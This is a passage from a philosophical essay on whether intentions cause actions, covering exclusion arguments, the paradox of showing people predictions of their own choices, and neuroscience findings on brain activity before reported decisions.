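Kim could say that this argument is about good explanations and not about causes. Mentioning the volunteer's intention may be more informative than mentioning state 37, but state 37 sent the signals that moved his finger. In Kim's view, causing something means producing it, and the two conditions only describe what depends on what.

List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained what producing is. They consider the suggestion that one thing produces another if it is enough to guarantee it in all sorts of circumstances, but a man who takes a contraceptive pill is guaranteed not to become pregnant, and the pill has nothing to do with it. Researchers who run a randomised trial are instead looking for something that makes a difference. The two conditions also concern what would happen, which doesn't depend on what anyone finds informative. We can test them by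 intervening, as researchers do when they steer a language model's internal activity to see whether its choices change.

This defends the intention well, but it is a poor reason to deny that state 37 was a cause. The pill didn't prevent a pregnancy, whereas state 37 set off the signals to the volunteer's muscles, so it would be very odd to say that it didn't cause his finger to move. *Difference-Making, Closure, and Exclusion* defends the natural principle that whatever is causally sufficient for something is a cause of it. If we accept that principle, state 37 is a cause even though state 38 would have had the same effect. Bermúdez and Cahen, in *Mental causation and exclusion*, go further and argue that treating causes as difference-makers doesn't help with the exclusion problem at all.

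The trouble comes from treating the intention and the neural state as competing causes. Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, argues that any view on which they compete faces counterexamples, and that a physicalist who doesn't identify mental properties with physical ones can reject the competition. Davidson's view suggests one way to reject it. The event in the volunteer's brain that produced the movement was both his being in state 37 and his intending to press left. The two conditions then determine which of the event's properties mattered to his pressing left, a question Davidson left open. Its being an intention to press left mattered, and the exact timing of a few neurons did not. So the mental description is relevant to the effect in a way that "made in Hoboken" is not. The volunteer would not have pressed left if his state had not been an intention to press left, whereas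 the window would still have broken if the brick had come from Newark.

### Intentions about things outside the head

What an intention is about may depend on more than the brain. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth, where the liquid that people call water is a different substance. A woman on Earth wants water and reaches for a glass. Her double on Twin Earth, whose brain is in the same state, reaches in the same way but wants the other liquid. So what she wants seems to make no difference to how her hand moves. This looks like the reasoning that counted against state 37, applied to desires and intentions.

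Yablo replies that this objection sets too strict a standard for causes. He requires only that no part of a cause would have done just as well without the rest, not that a cause beat every rival of any kind. He means "part" in the sense in which being red is part of being crimson. If a cause had to beat every rival, hardly anything would cause anything. He calculates that if each comparison between rivals were like a coin toss, there would be a 56% chance that two rivals would eliminate each other, and a 98% chance that none of five would survive. He also gives the example of his own anxiety, which he feels whenever he believes he is in Paris. There are so many ways of thinking of oneself as being in Paris that nobody could list the relevant states of his head without mentioning the city.

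Lalor thinks that the example of the double works only if we describe behaviour as bodily movement. He imagines a man, Theo, who wants briquettes for his grill but doesn't know that they are made of compressed coal dust. Theo finds a dealer in the phone book and buys some. In a community that used the word "briquettes" for something else, a man with the same brain would make the same movements and come home with different goods. If we want to explain why Theo came home with coal dust, then what his desire was about does make a difference.

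The technician could therefore find the state that moves the woman's arm by scanning her brain alone. But what makes that state an intention to make *tea* may depend partly on her past and her surroundings, so the technician might also have to know something about those to tell what she intends.

### What Malcolm and Kim would have to give up

On this view, Malcolm is wrong that the man would have climbed the ladder even without the intention, so a complete neural explanation doesn't rule out one that mentions his hat. Malcolm can keep his principle that a man who wants his hat will go after it if nothing stops him. He can also keep the requirement that an effect would not have happened without its cause, since the intention meets it.

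Someone who says that the volunteer's intention is his being in one of the 100 states rejects Kim's premise that intentions are distinct from physical causes. List and Menzies keep that premise, at least for properties, and deny that a sufficient physical state rules out a distinct mental cause. They can also accept that every movement has a sufficient physical condition, but not that every movement has a difference-maker among the most detailed physical states. The first view is easier to accept, since it doesn't require us to deny that state 37 caused anything. Beebee is fairly confident that some defence of mental causes will succeed without identifying them with physical causes, and thinks Woodward's is the most likely to.

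Both options assume that the volunteer could not have been in state 37 without the intention. A dualist epiphenomenalist denies this. He thinks the intention is a non-physical by-product of the neural state, as the movement of a barometer's needle is a by-product of air pressure. If we could remove the intention and leave state 37 in place, he says, the finger would still go down. The two conditions can't refute him, because he and the physicalist disagree about what would happen if the intention were missing. The physicalist can reply that nothing in a complete trace supports the idea of a separate by-product, and that the argument for idle intentions depends on that idea.

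Acting as one intended also takes more than an intention that makes a difference. *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* mentions a man whose intention to pull a trigger makes his hand shake with nerves. If the shaking fires the gun, his intention made the difference and the gun went off as he had planned, but he didn't fire it intentionally. To distinguish this from an ordinary shot, the technician would have to follow the trace from the intention to the finger and check whether the intention was still guiding the movement when the gun went off.

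## Whether a person could be shown the prediction of their own intention

If the technician handed the woman his printout at 7:59, she would read that she was about to fill the kettle because she wanted tea. She might fill it anyway, or she might make coffee to spite him. Some philosophers have argued that because she could defy the prediction, her decision is no illusion, even if the technician's trace is complete. Others reply that a simple electrical circuit can also do the opposite of what it is predicted to do when it is given the prediction.

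### Predicting and deciding

A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be making a gloomy forecast or announcing a plan. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* points out that we can't distinguish the two by grammar. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) distinguishes them by how the speaker would justify the remark. A student making a forecast will cite evidence, such as not having opened the book, while one who intends to fail will say what is attractive about failing, perhaps that it would get him out of law school. On Anscombe's test, a statement about the future expresses an intention if we can ask "Why?" and expect a reason for acting in reply.

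Anscombe also imagines a man going round a shop with a list, followed by a detective who writes down everything he buys. If both lists include butter but the man bought margarine, he made a mistake in his shopping, and the detective made a mistake in his record. The technician's printout is like the detective's list, except that the technician produces it beforehand. If the woman makes coffee instead of tea, the printout is wrong. But if she means to make tea and absent-mindedly reaches for the coffee, she has made a mistake in what she is doing.

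In *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, Hampshire and Hart (1958) argue that someone who has made up his mind is certain what he will do, or at least try to do, and that this certainty doesn't come from evidence about himself. While he is still making up his mind, he is not certain. So if he claims to know from his past behaviour what he is going to decide, they think either he has already decided or he is treating the act as something that will happen to him, not as up to him.

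Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, accepts the difference but rejects this conclusion. In one of her examples, neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime by controlling her thoughts. She believes them, so she predicts that she will walk. But to make her walk intentionally, rather than just move her legs, they have to make her decide to walk. She will decide by considering the reasons for taking a walk, and predicting that she will walk can't replace that decision.

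A person doesn't have to forget a prediction of her decision while she is deciding. Hieronymi describes someone wondering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend is sure that she will, and she trusts her friend's judgment enough to be sure too. She still hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons in the way her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them that way, she doesn't need to put the prediction out of her mind. If anything, she will be impressed by how well her friend knows her.

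Hampshire and Hart could say that the woman who adopts the child has already decided and just hasn't admitted it. Another of Hieronymi's cases is harder to explain this way. A woman pays neuroscientists to make her decide, at 7:30 every morning, to go for a walk. At 7:15 she sees the rain and decides to stay on the couch, but she is still confident that they will change her mind, and at 7:30 she thinks "eh, fine" and goes. She can't have already decided to walk, since she had just decided against it. She may be treating her decision as something the scientists will do to her, but nobody is doing anything to the woman who adopts the child. I see no contradiction in her being certain of a decision she has yet to make.

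Deciding would be pointless if the woman believed that her decision made no difference, but certainty about the outcome does not make it pointless. Hieronymi gives the example of a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does. The outcome is uncertain, but the patient has nothing to decide. The woman may be certain that she will fill the kettle, but only because she is certain that she will decide to. If she read the printout and simply waited for the tea, it would not get made.

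### MacKay's argument

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, thought that there was something wrong with any forecast of a choice from the chooser's own point of view. In *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay, 1960), he imagines a "super-scientist" who can calculate a man's decision from the state of his brain. If the scientist knows the truth before the man has decided, is the decision an illusion? MacKay allows, for the sake of argument, that the brain is completely deterministic. He still answers no, and in its developed form his argument, applied to the woman, goes like this:

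1. She can't come to believe something new without some change in her brain.
2. The technician's forecast describes her brain as it is before she has read it. If she believed the forecast, her brain would be different, and the description would be out of date. She would be wrong to believe it.
3. He might instead find a forecast that will be correct if she believes it. She would be right to believe that one. But if she didn't believe it, it would be incorrect, so she would not be wrong to disbelieve it either.
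4. Therefore no forecast is one that she would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve.

*Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (MacKay, 1970) contrasts showing a person a prediction of their own choice with predicting the date of an eclipse. Anyone who accepts the astronomers' theory and data has to accept the date. MacKay thinks that a choice is inevitable for the person making it only if there is a forecast of it that she would likewise have to accept, and that no such forecast exists.

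William Hasker objected that the technician could take into account everything that will affect her, including reading the forecast. If he correctly works out that she will believe it, then she is not able to disbelieve it, even though disbelieving it is logically possible. In *God's Foreknowledge and Prophecy*, Tinker (2004) defends MacKay's reply that Hasker has confused what she can bring herself to believe with what she is rationally obliged to believe. The distinction is fair, but it makes MacKay's conclusion weaker than it sounds, because most people who worry that their choices are inevitable are worried about what they are able to do.

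The argument also works better for a full description of her brain than for a forecast of one action. Perhaps the woman would fill the kettle at eight whatever she read at 7:59. She would then be right to believe the forecast, and wrong to reject it even if she went on to fill the kettle only out of habit. The third step therefore fails for this forecast, because she would be as mistaken to reject it as to reject the date of the eclipse. MacKay could reply that she still has to decide to fill the kettle. That is true, but it only means that the outcome depends on her decision, which Hieronymi can say without claiming that anything is wrong with the forecast.

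MacKay goes further and denies that the technician's description is true at all. He argues that nobody could be wrong to believe a truth, and that the woman would be wrong to believe this description, so it is only valid for onlookers. This doesn't follow. "Her friends are planning a party and she has no idea" can be true even though she could never correctly believe it. If somebody tells her, it stops being true, but nobody would conclude that it had been true only for her friends.

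### A box that does the opposite

The woman who makes coffee out of spite raises a different problem, which Michael Scriven described in 1965. Scriven considered someone determined to do the opposite of whatever a predictor forecasts. In one version, the predictor keeps the forecast secret, but the other person has the same information, repeats the calculation and acts against the result. Whether the forecast is right may then depend largely on which of them calculates faster.

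Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, has the predictor announce its forecast to the person. The person can then be replaced by a short computer program that prints 0 if the forecast is 1 and prints 1 if the forecast is 0. Either announcement will be wrong, even if the predictor has unlimited time and knows every line of the program.

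Following Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers, Takács sets out the contradiction in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. If P is the forecast and E is the event, a correct forecast requires that P = E. But the program ensures that E = not P, and no value of P satisfies both. Rummens and Cuypers identify three conditions that together produce the paradox: the predictor belongs to the same physical world as the thing it predicts, it reveals its forecast, and the thing acts against that forecast. Without any one of these conditions, the paradox disappears.

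The third condition is easy to overlook, because most people are not like Ismael's program. There are other ways to respond to an announcement:

| How the subject responds | After "1" | After "0" | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | 0 | 1 | None |
| Does 1 regardless | 1 | 1 | "1" |
| Does as forecast | 1 | 0 | Both |

If 1 stands for filling the kettle, a woman who wants tea and doesn't care what the technician thinks belongs in the second row. He can show her the printout and still be right, because seeing it doesn't change what she does.

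Takács concludes that an omniscient predictor is impossible and that "scientific determinism" therefore contradicts itself, but she defines scientific determinism to include predictability. If determinism means only that each state of the world fixes the next, the program is no counterexample, because it is fully deterministic. Ismael agrees that determinism survives. Part of her explanation is that nothing inside the world could know enough to be Laplace's predictor, but that doesn't explain this case, where the predictor can know everything relevant and still fail. The more important part is that the announcement is one of the causes of the output. The predictor knows exactly what would happen after either announcement, but both announcements would turn out false.

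Ismael also draws a positive lesson from cases like the one in the third row. If we ask a machine "What answer are you about to display?", it can't get the answer wrong. She thinks that decisions are similar, and treats them as a kind of self-fulfilling prediction. Whatever I decide, it will be true that I decided it, so I needn't consult the evidence first, and my decision then helps to bring about what I decided on. The comparison explains why people don't find out what they will decide by waiting to see. But a nervous speaker may predict that he will stammer, and stammer because he predicted it, without intending to. Ismael can reply that he wasn't free to predict whatever he liked, since he based his prediction on his previous speeches. In that case, he differs from someone who stammers on purpose in the kind of reason he has, as Anscombe said.

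### Announcing a probability

MacKay originally thought that a forecaster could never finish allowing for the effect of announcing a forecast. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, he discusses a man choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast. The forecaster has to allow for the effect of telling the man the forecast, then for the effect of that correction, and so on. But a forecaster doesn't always have to make these corrections one at a time.

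Two 1954 papers, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. In a simple example, 60% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a poll. Some of them like to help an underdog, so she loses one point for each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. If the pollster publishes 60%, she gets 50%, and the forecast is wrong. If he publishes 55%, she loses five points and gets 55%, as forecast. He can find this number by solving *p* = 60 − (*p* − 50).

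There is always a forecast that stays correct after it is announced if the response varies continuously with the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the response jump. Let *p* be the announced probability of an event, and *f*(*p*) its actual probability after the announcement. Both lie between 0 and 1, so *f*(*p*) can't be below *p* when *p* = 0 or above it when *p* = 1. Because *f* is continuous, it must equal *p* for at least one value of *p* from 0 to 1. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

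We can turn Ismael's program into a device of this kind. When it is told it will print 1 with probability *p*, it prints 1 with probability 1 − *p*. Forecasts of 0 and 1 still fail, because the device prints the opposite digit. But a forecast of one half is correct, because the device then prints 1 with probability one half.

Under this solution, the forecaster no longer says which number will appear, only how probable each is. The solution also depends on the device having some source of chance. If a device prints 1 whenever the announced probability of a 1 is below one half, and 0 otherwise, no announced probability can be correct. For example, if the forecaster announces one half, the device is certain to print 0.

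With a complete trace, even an announced probability of one half can be wrong. Suppose the device gets its "chance" from an ordinary physical process that generates a number between 0 and 1, and prints 1 if that number is less than 1 − *p*, where *p* is the announced probability of a 1. A technician who has traced the process may know that the number will be 0.3. He can then work out that the device will print 1 if he announces anything below 0.7, and 0 otherwise. Given what he knows, the probability of a 1 is always either 0 or 1, and whatever he announces will be wrong. One half was correct only for a forecaster who didn't know the number. If the process is random even in principle, one half remains correct for everybody.

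Elections are easier, because the pollster forecasts a share of the vote. Each voter may switch abruptly at some forecast, but if millions of voters switch at different forecasts, the total changes almost smoothly. The technician has to predict whether one woman will fill the kettle, which has only two possible outcomes.

### The sealed printout

None of this affects a forecast that the technician keeps from the chooser. He could seal the printout in an envelope, give it to a neighbour at 7:59 and have her open it at 8:05. MacKay accepts that such a forecast could be accurate if the brain is deterministic. He says that the chooser still has the power to falsify it, and that the forecaster is "only denying you the opportunity". This is true in the sense that the chooser would have made coffee if she had read the forecast and felt contrary. But she can't do anything about a forecast she hasn't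 seen, and MacKay later conceded that someone who thought he could defeat the onlookers' secret expectations would be deluding himself.

A sealed forecast can even predict that a man will defy a forecast he is told. When MacKay gave *Man as a Mechanism* as a talk, a listener, Major Hume, suggested that the scientist might calculate that a man told "porridge" would choose prunes out of cussedness. The scientist could then write down "prunes" and tell him "porridge". MacKay replied that the scientist couldn't claim that the man ought to believe what he was told, and that the written forecast would lose its validity if the man saw it. Both points are correct, but the written forecast still correctly predicts the man's choice if he doesn't see it.

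Hume also asked whether a computer could be programmed to behave in this way. Syrakos (2023), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, describes a simpler device, a box with a red bulb, a green bulb and a button of each colour. The predictor has to announce which bulb will light by pressing the button of that colour, but each button lights the bulb of the other colour. Every announcement is therefore wrong, though the box doesn't intend this. Syrakos concludes that the paradox reveals nothing about determinism and shows only that nobody can make a correct prediction by doing something that makes it false. He would like people to be more than physical systems, so he has no motive to play the paradox down.

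MacKay answered Hume that a computer can copy the logic of the situation but handles only tokens of beliefs, so nothing can be true or false for it. This separates his argument from the paradox, because he is asking what the woman would be right to believe, and that question doesn't arise for a box of bulbs. But his answer assumes that she has beliefs and the box doesn't, which an eliminativist won't accept. An eliminativist will say that ink on the printout affected the woman's eyes, her brain changed, and her hand went to the coffee, much as current went from the green button to the red bulb.

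A woman shown a printout of her predicted intention can't use it as a substitute for making up her mind, and if she is contrary enough, nobody can tell her correctly what she will do. A technician can still trace what happens in her brain when she reads the printout. If intentions are brain states, he should find the state that was leading her towards the kettle replaced by one that leads her to the coffee. Researchers have tried a simple version of this, in which people try to outwit a computer that is reading their brain activity. To find out whether either state is an intention, the technician has to look at what the states do, because her ability to defy the prediction doesn't settle that question.

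## Brain activity recorded before people report deciding

The technician might be able to read "tea" in the woman's brain a few seconds before she thinks she decided on it. In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues reported a gap of only a fraction of a second between brain activity and the moment people said they had decided. Neuroscientists still disagree about what happens during the gap, and about whether some of it comes from the way they analyse their recordings.

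### Libet and his successors

Libet's volunteers watched a dot travel round a clock face and moved a hand whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they said where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. During the task, electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow rise in electrical activity over the brain's motor areas before a movement. Other brain activity tends to hide this rise in a single recording, so researchers line up many recordings by the moment of movement and average them.

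*Action fluency and conscious intention* (Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard, 2026) reports that the volunteers placed the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before the movement, and that the readiness potential began some 300 milliseconds before the urge. Another summary, *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action*, gives that last gap as more than 350 milliseconds. Libet took the start of the readiness potential to be the moment the brain began the action, and argued that voluntary actions may start unconsciously.

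If the readiness potential made people aware that they were about to move, it should start earlier when the awareness comes earlier. Haggard and Eimer tested this in 1999 by letting people choose whether to move their left or right index finger. According to *Free Will and Neuroscience*, they found that the readiness potential tended to start later when awareness came early, so they ruled it out as the cause. Another signal, the lateralised readiness potential, did start earlier when awareness came early. It is the extra activity on the side of the brain opposite the hand about to move. It may contribute to the awareness, although a correlation can't show that it does.

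In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues extended the gap to several seconds. Their volunteers chose freely between two buttons while lying in a scanner that measures blood flow in the brain. A program trained on the scans predicted which button they would press, using activity in regions such as the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

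A program that predicts a volunteer's choice between two buttons with 60% accuracy gives little information about that choice, even if it does so seconds before the volunteer is aware of deciding. If both buttons are equally likely, learning which one was pressed gives one bit of information. After the prediction, the remaining uncertainty is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4, or about 0.97 bits, so the prediction supplies about 0.03 bits.

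If a volunteer happened to switch buttons on three trials out of five, we could match the scanner's 60% hit rate by always predicting the button she didn't press last time. So we can't tell from the hit rate alone whether the scanner picked up only a slight leaning or measured a definite decision badly. The second is possible because blood flow is a slow and indirect sign of what neurons are doing.

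Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) took much better measurements in *Single Neurons Predict Human Volition*, recording 1,019 individual neurons in twelve people who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. More and more neurons changed their firing rate over the 1.5 seconds before the time at which people said they had decided to move a finger. Using 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, the researchers could predict on single trials that a decision was coming, with over 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the reported time. On a two-way question, 80% accuracy provides about 0.28 bits of information, nearly ten times as much as 60%. However, they were predicting whether a decision was coming, while Soon predicted which button a volunteer would press.

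### How random drift can look like a decision

Suppose a dog wanders aimlessly about a large yard, and a camera saves only the last minute before each time it bumps into the fence. The average of these clips shows a dog heading steadily for the fence, as if it had decided to go there a minute in advance. Footage of the whole day would show that it hadn't, because it would include the many times the dog came near the fence and turned away.

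Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the readiness potential may arise in a similar way. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, use a version of their model in which a level of activity, *x*, drifts up and down until it crosses a threshold and sets off the movement. In each short interval Δ*t*, *x* changes by

(*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *c*ξ√Δ*t*

Here *I* = 0.11 is a constant upward push, *k* = 0.5 is a leak that pulls high values back down, ξ is a new random number each time, and *c* = 0.1 sets the strength of the noise. The threshold is 0.298.

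Without the noise, *x* would climb towards *I*/*k* = 0.22 and stay below the threshold, so the volunteer would never move. With the noise, *x* wanders around 0.22 with a standard deviation of *c*/√(2*k*) = 0.1, so it soon rises the extra 0.08 needed to cross the threshold. The effects of the noise fade gradually, so if *x* is high at one moment, it will probably still be fairly high half a second later. Averaging the stretches of *x* that lead up to crossings therefore gives a smooth rise lasting a second or more, although nothing special happened when the rise began. In this model, the nearest thing to a decision is the crossing, about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is close to when Libet's volunteers said they felt the urge.

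The model fits the shape of the readiness potential and the spread of times that people wait before moving. But Bogler and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that other models can do the same, such as one in which activity climbs in a straight line at a speed that varies randomly from trial to trial. The shape of the average readiness potential therefore can't establish that noise is responsible.

A more direct test compares brain activity before a movement with activity when no movement follows. In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues showed people a series of landscape pictures. On some trials the viewer pressed a key to make the picture disappear, and on others it disappeared by itself after a similar time. Average activity began to build up nearly a second before the keypress, but a program that compared the two kinds of trial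 could not reliably tell that a keypress was coming until about 100 milliseconds beforehand. The program seemed to do far better when the researchers instead compared the activity with an earlier stretch of the same trial, even with simulated noise. Fried and colleagues also used an earlier stretch for comparison, so slow drift may account for some of their 80%.

The journal's reviewers raised two good objections. The experiment had only 15 participants, and the recordings seemed to differ slightly from about half a second before the keypress, so a larger study might detect the movement earlier. The two kinds of trial also differed in whether anyone moved, so the result shows when brain activity becomes specific to a *movement*, and an intention to move may exist before that.

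### Interrupting people before they move

Researchers have to ask people about their intentions, but Libet asked only after people had moved, when the movement itself might have affected their answers. Gavenas and colleagues asked beforehand. They told 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press the space bar whenever they felt like it. If a tone sounded before they pressed, the students had to hold still and then say whether they had been preparing to press.

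In a similar experiment in 2019, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues had found a readiness potential before the tone when people said they had been preparing to move, but not otherwise. This seemed to show that the readiness potential goes with a conscious intention. However, the volunteers answered "yes" by moving at once, so some of these answers may have been movements already too far along to stop.

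Gavenas and colleagues separated out such movements by counting any press within 200 milliseconds of the tone as a failure to stop. These presses made up about a quarter of the interrupted trials and followed a clear readiness potential. On the remaining trials, the activity before the tone was the same whether students said "yes" or "no". The researchers calculated that the data were about eleven times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one. When they put the failures to stop back among the "yes" trials, the difference reappeared. The 2019 group had meanwhile run a new version in which people answered with the other hand, and they no longer found a difference either.

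The students don't seem to have been guessing, since they were more likely to say "yes" the longer a trial had lasted and seldom said they were unsure. They may have judged by what their brain activity did just after the tone. Schurger's model reproduced the results in simulations where a student said "yes" if activity kept climbing over the 200 milliseconds after the tone. The answer would then depend partly on something that happened after the question, as if a man were asked whether he had been about to get up and found out by noticing whether he still felt inclined to.

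But the simulations also matched if the answers had nothing to do with the readiness potential, and Gavenas and colleagues think this is more likely. Their other candidate is a rhythm over the motor cortex, at 12 to 20 cycles a second, which weakens before people move. It was slightly weaker before "yes" answers. This difference was significant in a standard test, but a Bayesian analysis of the same comparison was inconclusive.

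Huang and colleagues obtained a different result with a more meaningful task. Practised touch-typists had a minute to type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Now and then a tone sounded between words and a question appeared: "Were you about to type your next word?" Anyone who said yes then had to name the word.

People were more likely to say yes the closer they were to saying the next word. The chance of a yes reached one half about 1.1 seconds before the word in the first experiment and 1.3 seconds before it in the second. These figures are rough because the tone interrupted the word, so the researchers had to estimate when it would have come. Correcting for a bias in their method raised both figures to about 1.8 or 1.9 seconds. In the second experiment, they also recorded brain activity from 26 people and found a signal resembling the readiness potential that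 was stronger before "yes" answers than before "no" answers.

The brain evidence has some weaknesses. The signal before the tone was larger than the one before ordinary typing. It should have been smaller, because the tones came at varying distances from the next word, which would have blurred the averaged signal. The researchers also used the reported word to work out which hand would have typed its first letter. Activity had already shifted towards the matching side of the brain, but the shift was only just significant, and it was not significant when they reanalysed 20 of the participants in another way.

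Movements that were too late to stop probably don't explain why the two studies disagree. The typists' tones came, on average, less than 0.7 seconds after the previous word, while the usual gap between words was over two seconds, so few tones can have sounded when a finger was already moving. A better explanation may be that the typists had something definite to intend. A student waiting to press the space bar has no reason to press it now rather than a second later, so she may have little to notice, whereas a typist who has thought of "otter" can report it. Her "yes" may partly reflect having found a word in her memory, and Huang and colleagues admit that they can't fully separate this from getting ready to type. But someone who has settled on typing "otter" already intends to type it, even if she hasn't yet prepared the movement.

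The typists named the word they were about to type before typing it. Whatever the brain signals turn out to be, these answers count against the idea that people only ever make up their intentions afterwards to explain what they have done.

The answers also show that "when did she become aware of her intention?" can mean when she could first have reported it if asked, or when she noticed it unprompted. Matsuhashi and Hallett, who used tones in 2008, suggested that a weak intention may be available to someone who is asked about it, but has to grow stronger before she notices it unprompted. They estimated that the first stage came 1.4 seconds before the movement. If that is right, Libet's volunteers could have reported an intention, if asked, well before the time they gave.

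### Recordings from inside the brain

Unlike electrodes on the scalp, implants can record individual neurons. *Implicit mechanisms of intention* (Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes work with two paralysed people who had implants in the parietal cortex, a region that helps to plan movements. One of them, N.S., had been using her implant to play a virtual piano by attempting finger movements, which a program decoded. She said that sometimes "the keys just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it."

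In the first experiment, a cue told the participants either to shrug a shoulder or to try to squeeze a hand, and they chose when to do it. As in Libet's experiment, they used a clock to report when they felt the urge to move. Neural activity rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before the reported urge. The rise was visible on single trials, with a similar shape each time, so averaging can't have created it. It also began more than 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is the interval between a decision and a movement in Schurger's model. The activity lined up better with the movement than with the urge, which suggests that these neurons help to produce movements and don't directly produce the awareness of being about to move.

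The researchers traced the activity further back and found that it began soon after the cue, when N.S. or the other participant learned which movement to make. This led to a second experiment, in which N.S. decided before each cue whether to take part in that trial. She took part in about 65% of 286 trials. On those trials, the neurons' response to the cue depended on which movement it indicated. When she had decided not to take part, this response was absent or stopped almost at once. So the activity before her urge to move resulted from something she had already decided. The researchers couldn't find that earlier decision in the neurons they recorded, which suggests that another part of the brain carried it.

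In a third experiment, N.S. chose freely among three movements and had to move as soon as she decided. Information about her next movement appeared in the neurons at about the time she was making the current one, which on the slower trials was at least 1.9 seconds before the next movement. The information remained when the researchers subtracted the activity due to the current movement, so it didn't come only from habits in how she ordered her movements. This looks like a choice forming before she knew about it, although the researchers didn't ask her in this experiment when she felt she had chosen.

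Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied a paralysed man with 96 electrodes in his motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles. When a program detected that he was trying to close his hand, it stimulated his forearm to close his hand around a ball, and a tone followed 300 milliseconds later. To separate the attempt, the movement and the tone, the researchers could close his hand when he hadn't tried to, leave it still when he had, or leave out the tone. He reported when events happened using a clock like Libet's.

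| What happened | Reported time of intention | Reported time of movement |
|---|---|---|
| He tried, and his hand closed | 597 ms before | 526 ms before |
| His hand closed without his trying | None | 355 ms before |
| He tried, and his hand stayed still | 796 ms before | None |

The table gives the times relative to when his hand actually closed, or would have closed. When it stayed still, he placed his intention 200 milliseconds earlier than when it moved. Yet the researchers withheld the movement only after the program had detected his attempt. What happened after he formed the intention seems to have affected the time at which he thought he had formed it. This shift is more than half the size of Libet's gap. However, the researchers grouped trials of each kind together, so he may have come to expect his hand to stay still, and that expectation might have affected what he experienced.

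He also reported his movements as happening about half a second earlier than they did, perhaps because of his injury or his long practice with the implant. This makes the paper's main finding difficult to interpret. On average, neurons in his motor cortex began to fire 14 milliseconds after the time he gave for his intention, give or take about 120 milliseconds. But if he reported his intentions too early by the same amount as his movements, the firing began well before he was aware of intending anything. The program's output, based on the combined pattern from all the electrodes, began to differ between intended and unintended movements much earlier, 1.1 seconds before the hand closed. So even with one man and one implant, whether brain activity comes before the reported intention depends on which activity we measure.

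People with damage to the parietal cortex can still start movements when they choose, but they report feeling the urge to move at about the moment they move, whereas other people report it about 200 milliseconds earlier. So being aware of the urge in advance doesn't seem necessary for starting a simple movement.

### Contests with a predicting computer

The woman in the kitchen could defy the technician's forecast if he showed it to her in time. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, had people play a "duel" against a computer that tried to predict their movements from their brain activity just before they moved. When the computer detected a readiness potential, it showed a stop signal. Players could often cancel the movement even after the readiness potential had begun, but only until about 200 milliseconds before they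 would have moved.

This shows that people aren't yet committed to moving when the readiness potential starts. The players may already have intended to move at that point, since people can cancel intentions too.

Uri Maoz has run similar contests with people who have electrodes in the motor cortex. In the abstract of a talk, *Tracking the emergence of intentions in the human motor cortex*, Maoz reports that players had only a limited ability to steer their motor activity, even when doing so would have helped them win. About 250 milliseconds before they moved, the computer could reliably detect that they were committed to moving. Players said they already knew by then that they had decided, so a prediction made at that point doesn't reveal a decision they were unaware of.

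### What the early activity could be

The early activity could be an intention forming, a bias towards one action, or noise that looks like a decision after averaging. These experiments probably recorded some of each. N.S.'s parietal neurons are the best candidates for an intention, because their activity distinguished one movement from another and depended on whether she had decided to take part. If Soon's scans captured the volunteers' real state several seconds before they reported deciding, that state was a bias, because someone who is still 40% likely to press the other button hasn't settled on either. The early part of the readiness potential may be largely noise, at least when people have no reason to move at one moment rather than another.

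In Schurger's model, noise determines when the volunteer moves, but her intention can still help explain why she moves. Similarly, when a woman reaches into a box of identical tea bags, something has to settle which one she takes, and it needn't be a reason. Her intention to make tea still explains why she took a tea bag. Bratman's account of intentions as partial plans allows for this, because a partial plan leaves details to be filled in later.

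List and Menzies's two conditions for making a difference lead to the same conclusion. If the noise had been slightly different, a student who pressed the space bar after 3.9 seconds might have pressed it after 4.3, but she wouldn't have pressed it at all if she hadn't intended to take part. The constant push in Schurger's model can stand for that intention. Setting it to zero puts the threshold three standard deviations away instead of less than one, and the noise seldom reaches it. N.S.'s decisions to sit out some trials were close to a real test of this, and on those trials the activity that normally led to a movement didn't develop.

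Cheron and Cebolla (2026) point out in *The performance of mind* that Libet's volunteers had consciously decided to move a finger before any readiness potential began, and were late only in becoming aware of the exact moment. Many accounts of the experiment overlook this. But Libet could reply that the intention to move *now* is different from the earlier intention to move at some point, and may still start unconsciously. The recordings from N.S. give this reply some support.

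If he is right about that, people sometimes misreport their intentions. They may have an intention before they know about it, and the time they give for it may depend on how researchers ask and on what happens next. The findings don't show that intentions have no effect, because the early activity may itself be the intention. Wegner's conclusion that conscious will is an illusion therefore needs more support than Libet's gap provides. The findings also don't rule out the existence of intentions. An eliminativist can deny that any of these brain states is an intention, but could have denied it before anyone recorded them.

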